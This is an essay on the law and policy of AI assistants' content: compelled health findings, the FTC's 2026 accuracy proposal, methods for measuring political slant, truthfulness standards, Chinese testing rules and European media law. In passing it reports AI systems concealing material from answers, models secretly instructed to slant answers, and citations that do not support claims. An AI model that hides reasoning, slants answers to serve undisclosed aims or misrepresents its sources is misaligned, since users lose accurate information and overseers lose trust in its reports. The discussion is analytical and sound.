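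A further problem is that peer-reviewed papers can later be retracted. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study suggesting that the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine was killing Covid-19 patients, and retracted it 13 days later because nobody could verify the data. An assistant with a search tool could check each paper against a database of retractions, and the statute could excuse developers who did so. But that helps only after a journal has retracted the paper. *The Lancet* took 12 years to retract Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. During that time, it was a peer-reviewed finding relevant to any parent's question about the vaccine.

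A regulator could settle these disputes by publishing approved summaries. These would be consistent, but the state would in effect be writing the answers. Judges could decide case by case, but a developer would then learn what the law required only after breaking it. A private body such as Cochrane would be further from politics, at least until its decisions had legal force and every interested party had a reason to influence it. The glyphosate ruling also suggests that courts would not simply defer to the body's decisions.

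If a court treats the answers as the developer's speech, strict scrutiny applies, and Martínez's reasoning suggests the developer would almost certainly win. The statute has one advantage over Colorado's law, which is that it doesn't make companies warn people against their own products. But it covers every health question and requires the findings to appear in the answer itself.

The state's best argument comes from Justice Elena Kagan's separate opinion in *Chiles*. She wrote that courts have sometimes relaxed their review of content-based laws when there is no "realistic possibility that official suppression of ideas is afoot", and that viewpoint-neutral rules about speech in doctors' and counsellors' offices might qualify. The example statute doesn't specify a conclusion or stop anyone from speaking, so the argument might work if the statute covered only drug interactions. But a law that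 covered vaccines and gender medicine, and let officials choose the journals, would raise the suspicion that the state was suppressing ideas. Only one other justice joined Kagan's opinion, and her reasoning about doctors' and counsellors' offices might not extend to AI assistants.

If a court instead decides that the answers are nobody's speech, the statute could pass rational-basis review and still be unconstitutionally vague. Due process forbids vague laws, and it protects companies whether or not they are speaking. Judges usually tolerate more vagueness in business regulation, so the developer's case would be weaker than the California doctors'. But the developer could still raise the questions Shubb raised, and the state would need to answer them.

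### Milder designs

A state could impose a lighter duty, requiring an assistant to cite a source for each medical claim or tell the user that it has none. The developer would choose the source, so officials would have less opportunity to favour a conclusion, and the user could check it. But a citation may not support the claim beside it. Kevin Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that the sources GPT-4o gave when using web search did not support about 30 percent of its individual medical statements. Newer models may well do better. The duty would still compel speech, so Martínez's objection to making companies speak at all would apply. However, a statement about where an answer came from is easier to defend as plain fact than a statement about hormones.

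The law could instead require assistants to show disagreement when researchers are divided. This would have helped the woman asking about her heart more than a single finding would. But it would also help anyone who can manufacture a dispute, as tobacco companies did for decades by paying for research that cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. To prevent that, an official would have to decide which disagreements are genuine. A developer would also have to give its opinion on a controversy whenever a user raised one.

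Voluntary certification avoids most of the constitutional problems. From 1996 until 2022, a Swiss foundation, Health On the Net, let medical websites display its seal if they followed eight principles, such as stating their authors' qualifications and citing their sources. The seal certified a site's practices and did not guarantee that every page was correct. A similar program for AI assistants could test whether their citations support their claims and how quickly they stop relying on retracted papers. Several certifiers could compete, so that users who distrusted one could look for another's seal.

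Developers with the worst assistants would presumably not apply for certification, and many users would never look for a seal. A state could make certification more attractive with the kind of incentive Martínez suggested, such as protecting certified developers from some lawsuits. But as developers stood to lose more without the seal, certification would become less voluntary, and officials would care more about who ran the certifier.

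## Whether officials can enforce accuracy and neutrality without taking sides

A government could hold developers to their own promises of accuracy instead of telling them which findings to reproduce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices in the United States, proposed this approach in its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* on July 1, 2026. Under the proposal, a developer that secretly steers its model away from the answers users expect may be deceiving its customers, even if a state law requires the steering.

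In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, President Trump told the FTC to issue a policy statement on AI accuracy. The order targeted state laws that make developers alter the "truthful outputs" of their models. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the order singled out Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law, which xAI later challenged in court, as one that could "force AI models to produce false results".

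### From marketing to deception

To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company's claim, omission or practice was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that mattered to them. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains how the agency connects that test to the training of AI models.

Developers market their assistants as tools for solving problems, and the FTC infers from this a promise to give the best answer the technology allows. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the agency's evidence includes Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The agency thinks consumers believe this promise, and cites a figure that more than 90 percent of the time they accept AI output without further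 checking.

A developer breaks the promise if it deliberately makes a model pursue an aim that users did not ask for and would not expect. The FTC gives the hypothetical example of a developer that changes answers to factual questions to correct what it considers "historical injustices" in the facts. Google's image generator, which produced pictures of Black Nazis, is perhaps the closest known case, though Google had not wanted those pictures. If a model invented a drug dose, the developer would not have broken the promise, because the mistake comes from the limits of the technology. A company could still deceive people about how often such mistakes happen.

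The developer's motive is irrelevant because its customers end up with the same false belief about the product whether it wants to advance a cause, avoid bad publicity or obey a state law. The FTC fears that if Colorado can hold a developer liable when an employer or lender uses its model to discriminate, the developer will distort the model's output to protect itself. The agency thinks Colorado's replacement law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, poses many of the same problems.

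A developer can avoid liability by disclosing its aims clearly enough to change what customers expect. A sentence in the terms of service is not enough, and the more surprising the aim, the more prominently and persistently the developer must disclose it.

The FTC also argues that federal law preempts, or overrides, any state law that requires a company to deceive its customers. Congress has not said so, and the agency relies on an implied conflict between the two laws. Bilal Sayyed, a former director of the FTC's policy planning office, thinks this argument conflicts with what the agency says about disclosure. Sayyed (2026) points out in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* that a developer can obey both laws by changing its model as the state requires and telling its customers. Under the example statute, an assistant could display the required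 findings with a note that state law requires them, and nobody would be deceived. Arnold & Porter think the FTC might reply that laws like Colorado's are still an obstacle to the purpose of federal law, because they press developers to make changes that are hard to disclose fully. That is a weak reason to strike down a state law if a plain notice would prevent the deception.

### The case for the proposal

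Sayyed criticises most of the FTC's reasoning but agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know when its developer has designed it to serve some other purpose. This matters most when users can't detect the problem themselves. Suppose a developer advertises an impartial voting guide and secretly instructs it to describe one party's tax plans more warmly than the other's. Each answer might be accurate and polite, so a voter who read only a few would have no reason to suspect anything.

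The FTC could prove deception in that case just by comparing the advertisement with the instruction, without deciding whose tax plan was better. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues more broadly in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that the integrity of AI systems becomes a consumer protection issue as more people get their information through them.

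The proposal is also milder than a duty of balance. A developer could still sell a socialist or libertarian assistant if it disclosed the assistant's politics. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) oppose the proposal in *Comments of TechFreedom*, but they agree that an assistant may deceive users if it recommends products because of a hidden financial interest. A hidden political interest could mislead users just as much, but the First Amendment gives political speech more protection than advertising.

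### Objections from left and right

Some of the FTC's critics share its dislike of state AI laws. In the R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer agree that a patchwork of state rules is bad for developers, but warn against "algorithmic speech policing" by the federal government. Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño make a similar complaint in the libertarian Cato Institute's comment to the FTC, *Public Comment re* (2026), arguing that replacing many regulators with one doesn't help if the remaining one still burdens expression.

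A more basic objection is that no unsteered model exists for the FTC to compare a steered one with. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF's *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) point out that a developer has to teach a model which answers are better before it is useful, which always involves judgement. The three groups think an individual fact in an answer can be accurate or inaccurate, but that it makes little sense to call a model's behaviour as a whole accurate or inaccurate.

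They are right about the model as a whole, but the FTC doesn't always need a neutral baseline. For the voting guide, it could run the same model with and without the secret instruction and compare the answers. The objection is much stronger when the alleged slant comes from thousands of ratings during training, none of which anybody intended as political.

The groups also ask readers to imagine the same policy applied to newspapers. An agency would announce that newspapers promise the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideology must either change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) gives the example of Truthly, a Catholic chatbot that discloses its religious outlook but also advertises that it "tells you the truth". An official who found these messages confusing could accuse it of false advertising for giving Catholic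 answers.

Requiring disclosure may itself compel speech. A company is unlikely to say that it puts ideology ahead of accuracy, and in their comment, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF liken a required notice to that effect to being forced to profess a belief. Sayyed thinks the problem disappears if the developer may describe its aims factually and in its own words. The three groups would prefer a duty to publish the standing instructions a model receives, since that text already exists and publishing it requires no confession. They cite a 2026 study in which 89 percent of participants supported some transparency of this kind.

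The civil liberties and civil rights groups object most to the treatment of discrimination. ACLU (2026) argues that a developer's choices about what its model may say are editorial, but that using a model to choose tenants or employees is conduct, which states may regulate. It adds that customers may well expect an AI tool to comply with anti-discrimination law, in which case complying can't deceive them.

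The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) objects that the FTC doesn't identify any consumer whom a developer deceived by complying with a state law. It also argues that removing bias doesn't make a system less accurate, since bias often causes the errors. The ACLU gives the example of a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended more men than women for jobs because the men had looked for work more aggressively, which had nothing to do with their qualifications. The National Consumer Law Center makes the same argument in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*.

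This is a good answer where the data are misleading. It is less complete where two groups really do differ, for example in how often they default on loans, because forcing a model to approve both at the same rate can make its predictions worse. A state may have good reasons to accept worse predictions, but the FTC is right that they can result.

The FTC will find it hardest to answer the objection that nearly all its examples lean the same way politically, including "equity", avoiding disparate impact and "left-wing ideology". Yet the proposal exempts developers' cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect. Sayyed notes that an undisclosed safety refusal also steers users away from what they asked for. He would require disclosure of any hidden aim that defeats a proven expectation and matters to consumers, whatever its politics. He also criticises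 the evidence that developers secretly distort facts, which consists mainly of one news story about an Anthropic employee's remarks.

The FTC's two sitting commissioners, both Republicans, approved the proposed policy statement for publication, and the public had until July 31 to comment. The agency does not appear to have adopted a final version. A final version would only announce how the FTC intends to apply the law, and courts could disagree. But a developer might change its model to avoid an investigation long before a court ruled.

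### False advertising and disputed facts

The FTC has plenty of experience with false claims about AI products. Workado advertised a tool that detected AI-written text with 98 percent accuracy, but the agency said tests on ordinary writing found 53 percent. DoNotPay promoted its chatbot as a "robot lawyer" comparable to a human one. Officials can test such claims without taking a position on any public controversy. To check the detector, for example, they only need texts that they know were written by a person or by AI.

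In 2004 the campaign group MoveOn asked the FTC to investigate Fox News for calling itself "Fair and Balanced". The chairman, Timothy Muris, declined because the agency could not judge the slogan without judging the news. Szóka and colleagues point out that encyclopedias have made similar promises for a century, including a 1922 encyclopedia that claimed to be free of political and religious bias. They add that the FTC has pursued encyclopedia publishers only over how they sold their books.

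Books of medical advice are a harder case, because many of their claims can be tested. In *Rodale Press* (1967), the FTC acted against advertisements suggesting that readers of a health encyclopedia could prevent most diseases. It said it was judging the advertisements, not the book, but an appeals court later set aside the order because the FTC had changed its theory during the case. In *FTC v. Agora Financial* (2021), the FTC sued the publisher of a guide to type 2 diabetes. The judge found two misleading claims in the advertising, but would not test the guide's medical advice against scientific evidence as if the publisher were selling a drug. The FTC had not shown that the advice was "patently false", and the judge preferred to leave untested theories to debate among doctors.

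Sayyed would limit the FTC to enforcing promises it can verify, such as a claim that a model follows a stated rule, consults named sources or avoids certain data. This limit seems right, because an official can check a developer's claim that it gives its model no political instructions by reading the instructions, but would have to decide what counts as fair before checking a claim that the model is fair.

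Whether officials can enforce a promise of "accurate" answers depends on the question. They could check an assistant's answers about drug doses against standard references, and a developer that advertised an error rate should have to support it. But "accurate" can't mean much when the user asks whether affirmative action is just. The FTC's proposal covers both kinds of question, and its theory of a single implied promise makes it easy to move from policing answers about facts to policing answers about values.

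### How researchers measure slant

Officials could more credibly claim to be impartial if they could measure neutrality the way they measure a detector's accuracy. Measuring neutrality already matters outside the FTC, because the federal purchasing principles require neutral models and the energy department suggests testing for neutrality with matched prompts.

The simplest way to measure a model's political leaning is to give it a political questionnaire. David Rozado (2024) gave 24 models 11 tests designed to place people on a political spectrum, and most came out left of centre. The method costs little and is easy to repeat. However, Paul Röttger and colleagues showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) that models often give different answers when they can reply in their own words than when they must choose from a list. Users rarely ask an assistant to choose from a list,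 so the results may be a poor guide to the answers they see.

Paired prompts are closer to ordinary use. Suppose a researcher asks a model for a short essay arguing that voters should have to show photo identification and, in a separate conversation, for one arguing the opposite. Both essays are fluent, contain no errors and cite some evidence. But the essay in favour of identification ends with a warning that such laws may stop poor people from voting, while the essay against it ends without mentioning any concern about fraud. Neither essay would look biased on its own, but comparing them shows that the model argued wholeheartedly for only one position.

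The researcher repeats this with 200 pairs of requests on different subjects. If the model treats both sides equally in 180 of them, it scores 90 percent, but that score does not show which side the model favours in the other 20. The model would have a consistent slant if 18 of those 20 favoured the left, but would only be erratic if ten favoured each side. A model can also get a perfect score by refusing every request or writing equally bad essays for both sides, so researchers need to measure refusals and quality too.

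A third approach is to have members of the public from different political parties read the answers and say whether they lean left or right. This avoids having researchers decide what counts as slanted, but the ratings are impressions, which may depend as much on the reader as on the answer.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic found

*Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs*, published in October 2025, describes OpenAI's method. OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, wording the questions on each topic in five ways, from hostile liberal through neutral to hostile conservative. Another model graded the answers for five faults: expressing political opinions as its own, covering only one side, inflaming the user's feelings, dismissing the user's view, and refusing to engage without good reason.

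The models did well on neutral questions and worse on emotional ones. Strongly worded liberal questions made them less objective than strongly worded conservative ones. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for bias than their predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed any political bias. That estimate covers answers on all topics, and most people ask ChatGPT about things like recipes and computer code, so the share of biased answers to political questions would be much more informative.

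The following month, Anthropic published *Measuring Political Bias in Claude*, which tested six models with 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including essays, stories and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. The table gives the share of pairs in which each model treated the two sides evenly.

| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
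| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The differences among the top four are too small to mean much. Anthropic was also grading its own models, though it got similar results when it used GPT-5 as the grader. On a sample of answers, the two companies' models agreed with each other more often than human graders did. This agreement shows that the grading is consistent, but two models trained on similar text could make the same mistakes.

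Anthropic also measured how often each model acknowledged opposing arguments. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46 percent of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 28 percent, although their even-handedness scores were almost identical. Which model is more neutral depends on whether a neutral assistant should mention the other side when a user asks for a persuasive essay, and no measurement can settle that question.

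All these models have since been replaced, so the scores are a poor guide to current assistants. The test designs are more useful because they show how many choices a tester must make. Both companies concentrated on American politics, and each decided which topics to include, how to phrase each side's question and which faults to count. A regulator would have to make the same choices, and developers would then train their models to pass its test.

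### What users perceive

In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed more than 10,000 Americans answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Each participant compared two models' answers to the same question and judged whether either was slanted, and in which direction. This produced about 180,000 judgements.

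On 18 of the 30 questions, both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a stronger slant, but the agreement is notable because Democrats had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. People saw the most slant in OpenAI's models and the least in Google's. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, people in both parties found the answers less slanted, and Republicans became somewhat more interested in using the models. The neutral answers also expressed more ambivalence, which suits some questions better than others.

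Participants saw the second strongest left-wing slant in models from xAI, which advertises Grok as truth-seeking. Six months later a newer Grok came second for even-handedness in Anthropic's test. The model may have improved. But both results could also be accurate for the same assistant if it writes equally good essays for each side on request and leans left when a user simply asks for the answer.

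### Equal treatment, evidence and approval

The methods can give conflicting results because paired prompts test whether a model treats two sides equally, while surveys test whether the public thinks an answer is fair. Neither tests whether the answer fits the evidence, which is what the FTC's proposal is supposed to protect.

Courts and state audits found nothing close to the amount of fraud that would have changed the result of the 2020 presidential election, so an accurate assistant should say that fraud didn't decide it. Polls have repeatedly found that most Republicans doubt Joe Biden won legitimately, and many of them would presumably call that answer slanted. An assistant could please more people by saying that the matter is disputed, but that would give users a false impression of the evidence. If it instead wrote equally convincing essays for both sides, it would probably have to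 invent evidence for one of them. Accuracy can also conflict with the appearance of neutrality when the facts are awkward for the left. Nuclear power has killed far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal, and some environmentalists might consider that claim industry propaganda.

There is experimental evidence that AI models can treat two sides equally and still be less accurate when arguing for one of them. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had models argue for candidates in conversations with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. In all three countries, the models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. A test that measured only how willingly and fluently a model argued for each side would have missed this difference. Detecting it requires someone to check the facts, and people who distrust the fact-checkers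 will distrust the score.

Rozado and Philip Tetlock's *Assessing Political Bias in AI Systems* (2026) separates a model's viewpoint preferences from its epistemic integrity. Roughly, a model might lean towards one side's values and still handle evidence honestly, or appear moderate and handle it badly. An official who found that a model applied a stricter standard of evidence to claims that helped conservatives would have a better case against its developer than one who found only that it favoured higher taxes. Rozado and Tetlock also warn, in a passage quoted in the comment by Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF, that a representative group of human raters would still tend to pass on the assumptions and biases of their own society and time. Approval by such a group would therefore not show that a model is neutral.

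Equal treatment of opposing views seems best for questions that no experiment can settle, such as whether abortion is wrong, and fidelity to evidence seems best for factual ones, such as whether vaccines cause autism. Many disputes involve both kinds of question. Whether a country should admit more immigrants depends partly on how immigration affects wages and partly on what people owe to foreigners. Someone must decide which parts of such a dispute are open, as OpenAI did when it told its models to present both sides on euthanasia but not on slavery. An official who makes that decision has taken a side before measuring a model's accuracy or neutrality.

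The FTC could try to avoid this by demanding neutrality on every subject. The Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF comment argues that this would still be viewpoint discrimination, because it would forbid developers to build a model with any outlook. That is debatable, since the rule would treat every outlook alike. But officials would have to examine what an assistant said to apply the rule, so it would at least be content based. And after *Moody*, a state's wish for a better balance of opinion does not justify regulating private speech.

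### Approximating neutrality

Jillian Fisher and colleagues (2025) accept most of these difficulties in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It*. They argue that training data, design choices and users all introduce some bias, and that people disagree about what neutrality is. But they borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, so one assistant can be more neutral than another even if neither is perfectly neutral. They think greater neutrality is worth pursuing because it makes manipulation less likely.

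Several techniques can bring AI closer to neutrality. For a single answer, a model can refuse, avoid taking a position, present a range of reasonable views, or disclose that its answer is slanted. A developer can apply one standard across a whole system or publish information about the system's biases. A society can also get closer to neutrality by having many assistants with different outlooks, even if none of them is neutral.

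Every technique has drawbacks. Refusing to discuss whether a law is unjust leaves the user no wiser and may help whoever benefits from the law. Presenting a range of reasonable views requires deciding which views are reasonable. A variety of assistants helps only if people use more than one, or at least know what kind they are using. Someone who picks an assistant because it agrees with them may end up worse informed than if there were only one, bland assistant.

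However, the techniques that look less neutral may be the ones officials can promote most neutrally. Officials can encourage variety through competition law without looking at any assistant's answers, and they can require developers to publish certain facts about their systems. But if they order assistants to present all reasonable views, they must decide which views are reasonable.

### Who would judge the truth

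A government might require AI systems to be truthful without requiring them to be neutral. *Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, proposes holding AI systems to a higher standard of truthfulness than people. The law punishes human lies only in special settings such as courtrooms and advertisements, partly because it is hard to prove what a speaker believed. The paper suggests avoiding that problem by judging the statement itself rather than the speaker's state of mind.

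Their standard was that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system should have been able to tell. An assistant that overstates the safe dose of a common drug tenfold would violate this standard, but one that repeats a finding every expert accepts would not, even if the finding later turns out to be wrong. Institutions would test systems before release and judge complaints about them afterwards. The standard would cover the hallucinations that the FTC leaves out, and would not require proof of a hidden agenda.

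The same paper warned that political interests could capture the bodies that judge truth and use them for censorship and propaganda. It also suggested that early standards could matter a great deal because they set precedents. A captured body could skew public debate even if all its rulings were correct, by investigating every doubtful statement about one party's record and none about the other's.

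The FTC's proposal shows how easily officials could start taking sides. The agency traditionally had members from both parties, but President Trump removed its two Democrats in March 2025. That December he ordered it to write the statement, and the examples in the draft match his administration's complaints about AI. This doesn't prove that the commissioners would bring unfair cases, but a developer whose accurate answer displeased the White House would have reason to fear one. A later administration could use the same wording against answers about climate change or policing.

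A legislature could guard against bias by requiring the judging body to publish its evidence, choose cases at random instead of responding to complaints, and have people with opposing politics review each ruling. It could also confine the body to claims that nearly all informed people agree are false. Partisans would then have much less power to gain by taking control of the body, but the body would also do less good, because developers already have strong commercial reasons to get those answers right.

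## What content duties have done in China and Europe

China tests AI assistants for conformity with official values. European countries have long made media companies print replies, treat other publishers fairly or give public broadcasters a prominent place. These laws offer some evidence of what compulsion does in practice, though most of the European ones predate chatbots.

### China's core socialist values

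The "core socialist values" are twelve ideals that the Chinese Communist Party promotes, including patriotism, harmony and, as the party understands them, democracy and freedom. In April 2023 China's internet regulator proposed that AI-generated content "shall embody" these values, as Zhang reported in *China's New AI Regulations* (2023). The final rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, took effect that August and require providers and users of AI services to uphold the values. The Decoder described these rules as milder than the draft. They require companies to take effective measures towards the goal rather than achieve it in every answer, and they dropped the draft's fine of up to 100,000 yuan. The rules don't apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China.

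Engineers cannot test a model for harmony, so officials defined the duty in numerical terms. China's national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on November 1, 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the organisations that helped draft it. The standard lists 31 risks, from inciting separatism and "harming the national image" to sex discrimination and breach of copyright.

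A company compiles at least 2,000 questions that might draw out such content and updates them every month. Testers put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks. The company also compiles at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, and testers try at least 300 of each. The model should refuse at least 95 percent of the first group and no more than 5 percent of the second. The second group covers China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, as well as subjects such as health.

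An assistant that refuses to discuss politics at all could satisfy an ordinary censorship law, but it would fail this test, which allows a model to refuse at most 15 of 300 questions that it should answer. The standard does not supply the answers, but answers about China's political system must not harm the national image, which leaves little room for criticism. The 90 percent requirement applies to the model's output before any filtering, so companies have a strong reason to change the model itself in training.

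The standard also calls for companies to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". Many Western supporters of regulation want something similar for health answers. The Chinese example suggests why opponents worry, since a regulator that can test medical answers against the mainstream view can use the same procedure for answers about Taiwan.

It is uncertain how strictly officials enforce all this. The standard is formally only recommended, and the question banks and refusal limits are in an appendix "for reference", though the 90 percent requirement is in the main text. But companies have to register public AI services with the authorities, and officials can use the standard when they assess those services. According to a note to the English translation, it is doubtful that the stricter parts are enforceable when Chinese developers compete so fiercely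 and update their models so often.

### How Chinese models answer political questions

Researchers have repeatedly found that Chinese models avoid subjects that are sensitive in China or give slanted answers about them, but the reason is harder to establish. A model might do this because the law requires it, because censors had already shaped the text it was trained on, or because its developer is cautious about politics in general.

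*InfoOps Bench* (2026) measures how readily 19 models comply with requests to promote political claims. It compares benign claims with claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting and human rights documents. A model that is only cautious should comply with both groups at similar rates, and for ten of the models the rates were within 10 percentage points of each other. Claude Opus 5 complied with 83 percent of the requests critical of China and only 70 percent of the benign ones. *InfoOps Bench* attributes part of the low compliance of two Chinese developers' models to political censorship rather than caution about propaganda.

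Other studies have looked for where the censorship happens. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 through DeepSeek's own service, asking it in Mandarin to comment on 646 sensitive topics. Sometimes the service returned an error message instead of an answer, which suggests a filter. In other cases, sensitive material appeared in the model's written reasoning but not in its answer. The model had evidently learned this material, so gaps in its training text can't fully explain the censorship.

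*R1dacted* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 declined questions that other models answered, even when it ran outside the company's service and without the company's filters, so those filters can't explain the refusals. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the behaviour persists in several languages and passes to other models trained on R1's output. People abroad who download R1 therefore get a model that avoids these subjects, even though the Chinese rules do not protect or bind them. DeepSeek apparently did not make a separate version for these users, whereas Anthropic made one for the American government.

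*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) found a pattern of internal activity associated with the Chinese government's positions in versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. In tests using 30 neutrally worded questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Taiwan, suppressing the pattern made the models more likely to discuss the Tiananmen massacre, and strengthening it made their answers more favourable to the government. The paper also found a pattern for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama, which no American law requires, so a national slant inside a model does not prove that there is a legal duty behind it.

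In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), Noels, Bied and colleagues questioned 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models in the six official UN languages about political figures. Models from all three groups sometimes refused to answer or left out important facts, mostly in ways that suited the developer's home audience.

These studies make it very likely that Chinese state pressure affects what the models say, but they do not isolate the effect of the 2023 rules or the testing standard. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, months before the standard took effect, although an official technical document had set similar tests in 2024. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* also points to a 2017 cybersecurity law and 2020 content rules that already made companies filter what they published. A better test would compare a developer's mainland assistant with one it offers only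 abroad, or follow the same assistant before and after November 2025.

### How European courts weigh an order to publish

European judges rarely treat an order to publish as invalid in itself. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to restrict expression if the restriction is prescribed by law and necessary in a democratic society for a purpose such as protecting someone's reputation. Courts ask whether the burden is proportionate to the benefit.

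Companies can also invoke the freedom to conduct a business, which Article 16 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects, but courts allow governments to limit it more easily. In Austria, Sky had paid millions of euros for exclusive rights to Europa League football. EU law let the public broadcaster, ORF, show short extracts in its news and pay no more than the cost of providing access. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the law because it thought the public's interest in information outweighed Sky's interest in charging for the extracts.

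No top court has decided how this balance applies to AI. In *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen*, a legal opinion for Germany's media authorities, Oster and Busch (2026) argue that a model has no rights but that its provider has business freedom and, in principle, freedom of expression. They expect courts to protect an answer more strongly the more closely it reflects a human decision. This approach seems better suited to AI than the American question of whether output is speech, because a judge could give more weight to a developer's considered policy on euthanasia than to a drug dose its model invented.

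In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held that two sets of Russian penalties violated Google's freedom of expression, as McGonagle explains in *Violation of Big Tech's free speech rights by Russia* (2025). The first set concerned an order to host content. YouTube had suspended the account of Tsargrad, a Russian television channel whose owner was under American and EU sanctions for supporting Russia's aggression against Ukraine. Russian courts ordered Google to restore the account and imposed a penalty that doubled every week. The second set were fines for leaving up videos, some of them political, that officials considered unlawful. In its judgment, *Google LLC and Others v. Russia* (2025), the European court also faulted the Russian courts for not adequately explaining why they had jurisdiction over the Tsargrad dispute.

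Muraca (2026), in *Recommender systems, platform power and the case Google LLC and others*, worries that the ruling could weaken protection against powerful platforms in democracies. It might, but the penalties were so extreme and the reasoning so poor that a government with a modest, carefully drafted duty could easily distinguish its case from this one.

### The right of reply

Many European countries give people a right to reply to factual claims the press makes about them, and EU law requires such a right for television. The US Supreme Court struck down Florida's right-of-reply law in *Tornillo*, but the European Court of Human Rights generally accepts such laws. In *Melnychuk v. Ukraine* (2005), it said that newspapers normally decide what to print, but that a state may sometimes have to make one publish a reply. The applicant, a poet, still lost because his reply to a bad review included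 obscene abuse of the critic. In 2017, the court found no violation when Turkey made a newspaper publisher print a reply.

In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Poland could require editors to print a reply or explain their refusal, but held that its punishment of one editor was excessive. The editor, Kaperzyński, had neither printed a mayor's reply to an article about the local sewage system nor explained why. The Polish courts had given him a suspended sentence and banned him from journalism for two years.

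These rights probably don't reach most AI assistants. In Germany, for example, the online right of reply covers journalistic publications, and a general-purpose assistant may not be one. A reply would also work poorly as a remedy. A newspaper can print it for roughly the same readers who saw the original, but an assistant may have made the false statement to one person in a private conversation. The assistant would have to attach the reply to future answers, most of which might not repeat the mistake.

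### Germany's ban on discrimination

Since 2020 Germany has forbidden large search engines and social networks to discriminate against journalistic publications. A company may rank articles by its own criteria, which it must publish. But it may not depart from those criteria to help or hinder an outlet unless it has a good reason, and the criteria themselves may not unfairly hinder some outlets. The ban is therefore more like a duty to apply one's own rules consistently than like American must-carry rules.

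The ban is harder to apply to assistants with search tools because they write answers as well as choose links. Oster and Busch think the ban generally covers the links, since they lead to other people's work, but they regard the answer as the provider's own content. A Munich court took the same view of the answer when it held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results (Connor, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, 2026).

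Two German state media authorities opened proceedings against Google and Perplexity, an AI search company, according to heise online's *AI Overviews*. Reuters' *German media regulator says Google's AI Overviews subject to German media law* reports that on July 14, 2026, a commission representing all 14 state media authorities ruled that German media law applies to Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity. The Decoder's *Germany puts Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity under media law* adds that the regulators accused Google of making links to journalism less prominent. They also decided that the EU's exemption from liability for other people's content does not cover AI answers.

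Treating an answer as the provider's own content makes the provider responsible for it, but also strengthens the claim that the provider is speaking. Companies don't always want to make that claim. Oster and Busch cite a case in Kiel over false, automatically generated information about a business. The defendant chose not to rely on freedom of expression, compared itself to a search engine, and said it had no interest in spreading any particular opinion.

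In October 2025, the joint broadcasting commission of Germany's states proposed adapting their media treaty to services such as ChatGPT and Gemini (Rundfunkkommission, 2025). *Broadcasting Commission publishes key points for new state digital media treaty* (Meese, 2025) lists diversity of opinion and the financing of journalism among the reform's aims. The states were still planning a new treaty in September 2026, according to taz's *Staatsvertrag zu KI-Plattformen* (2026).

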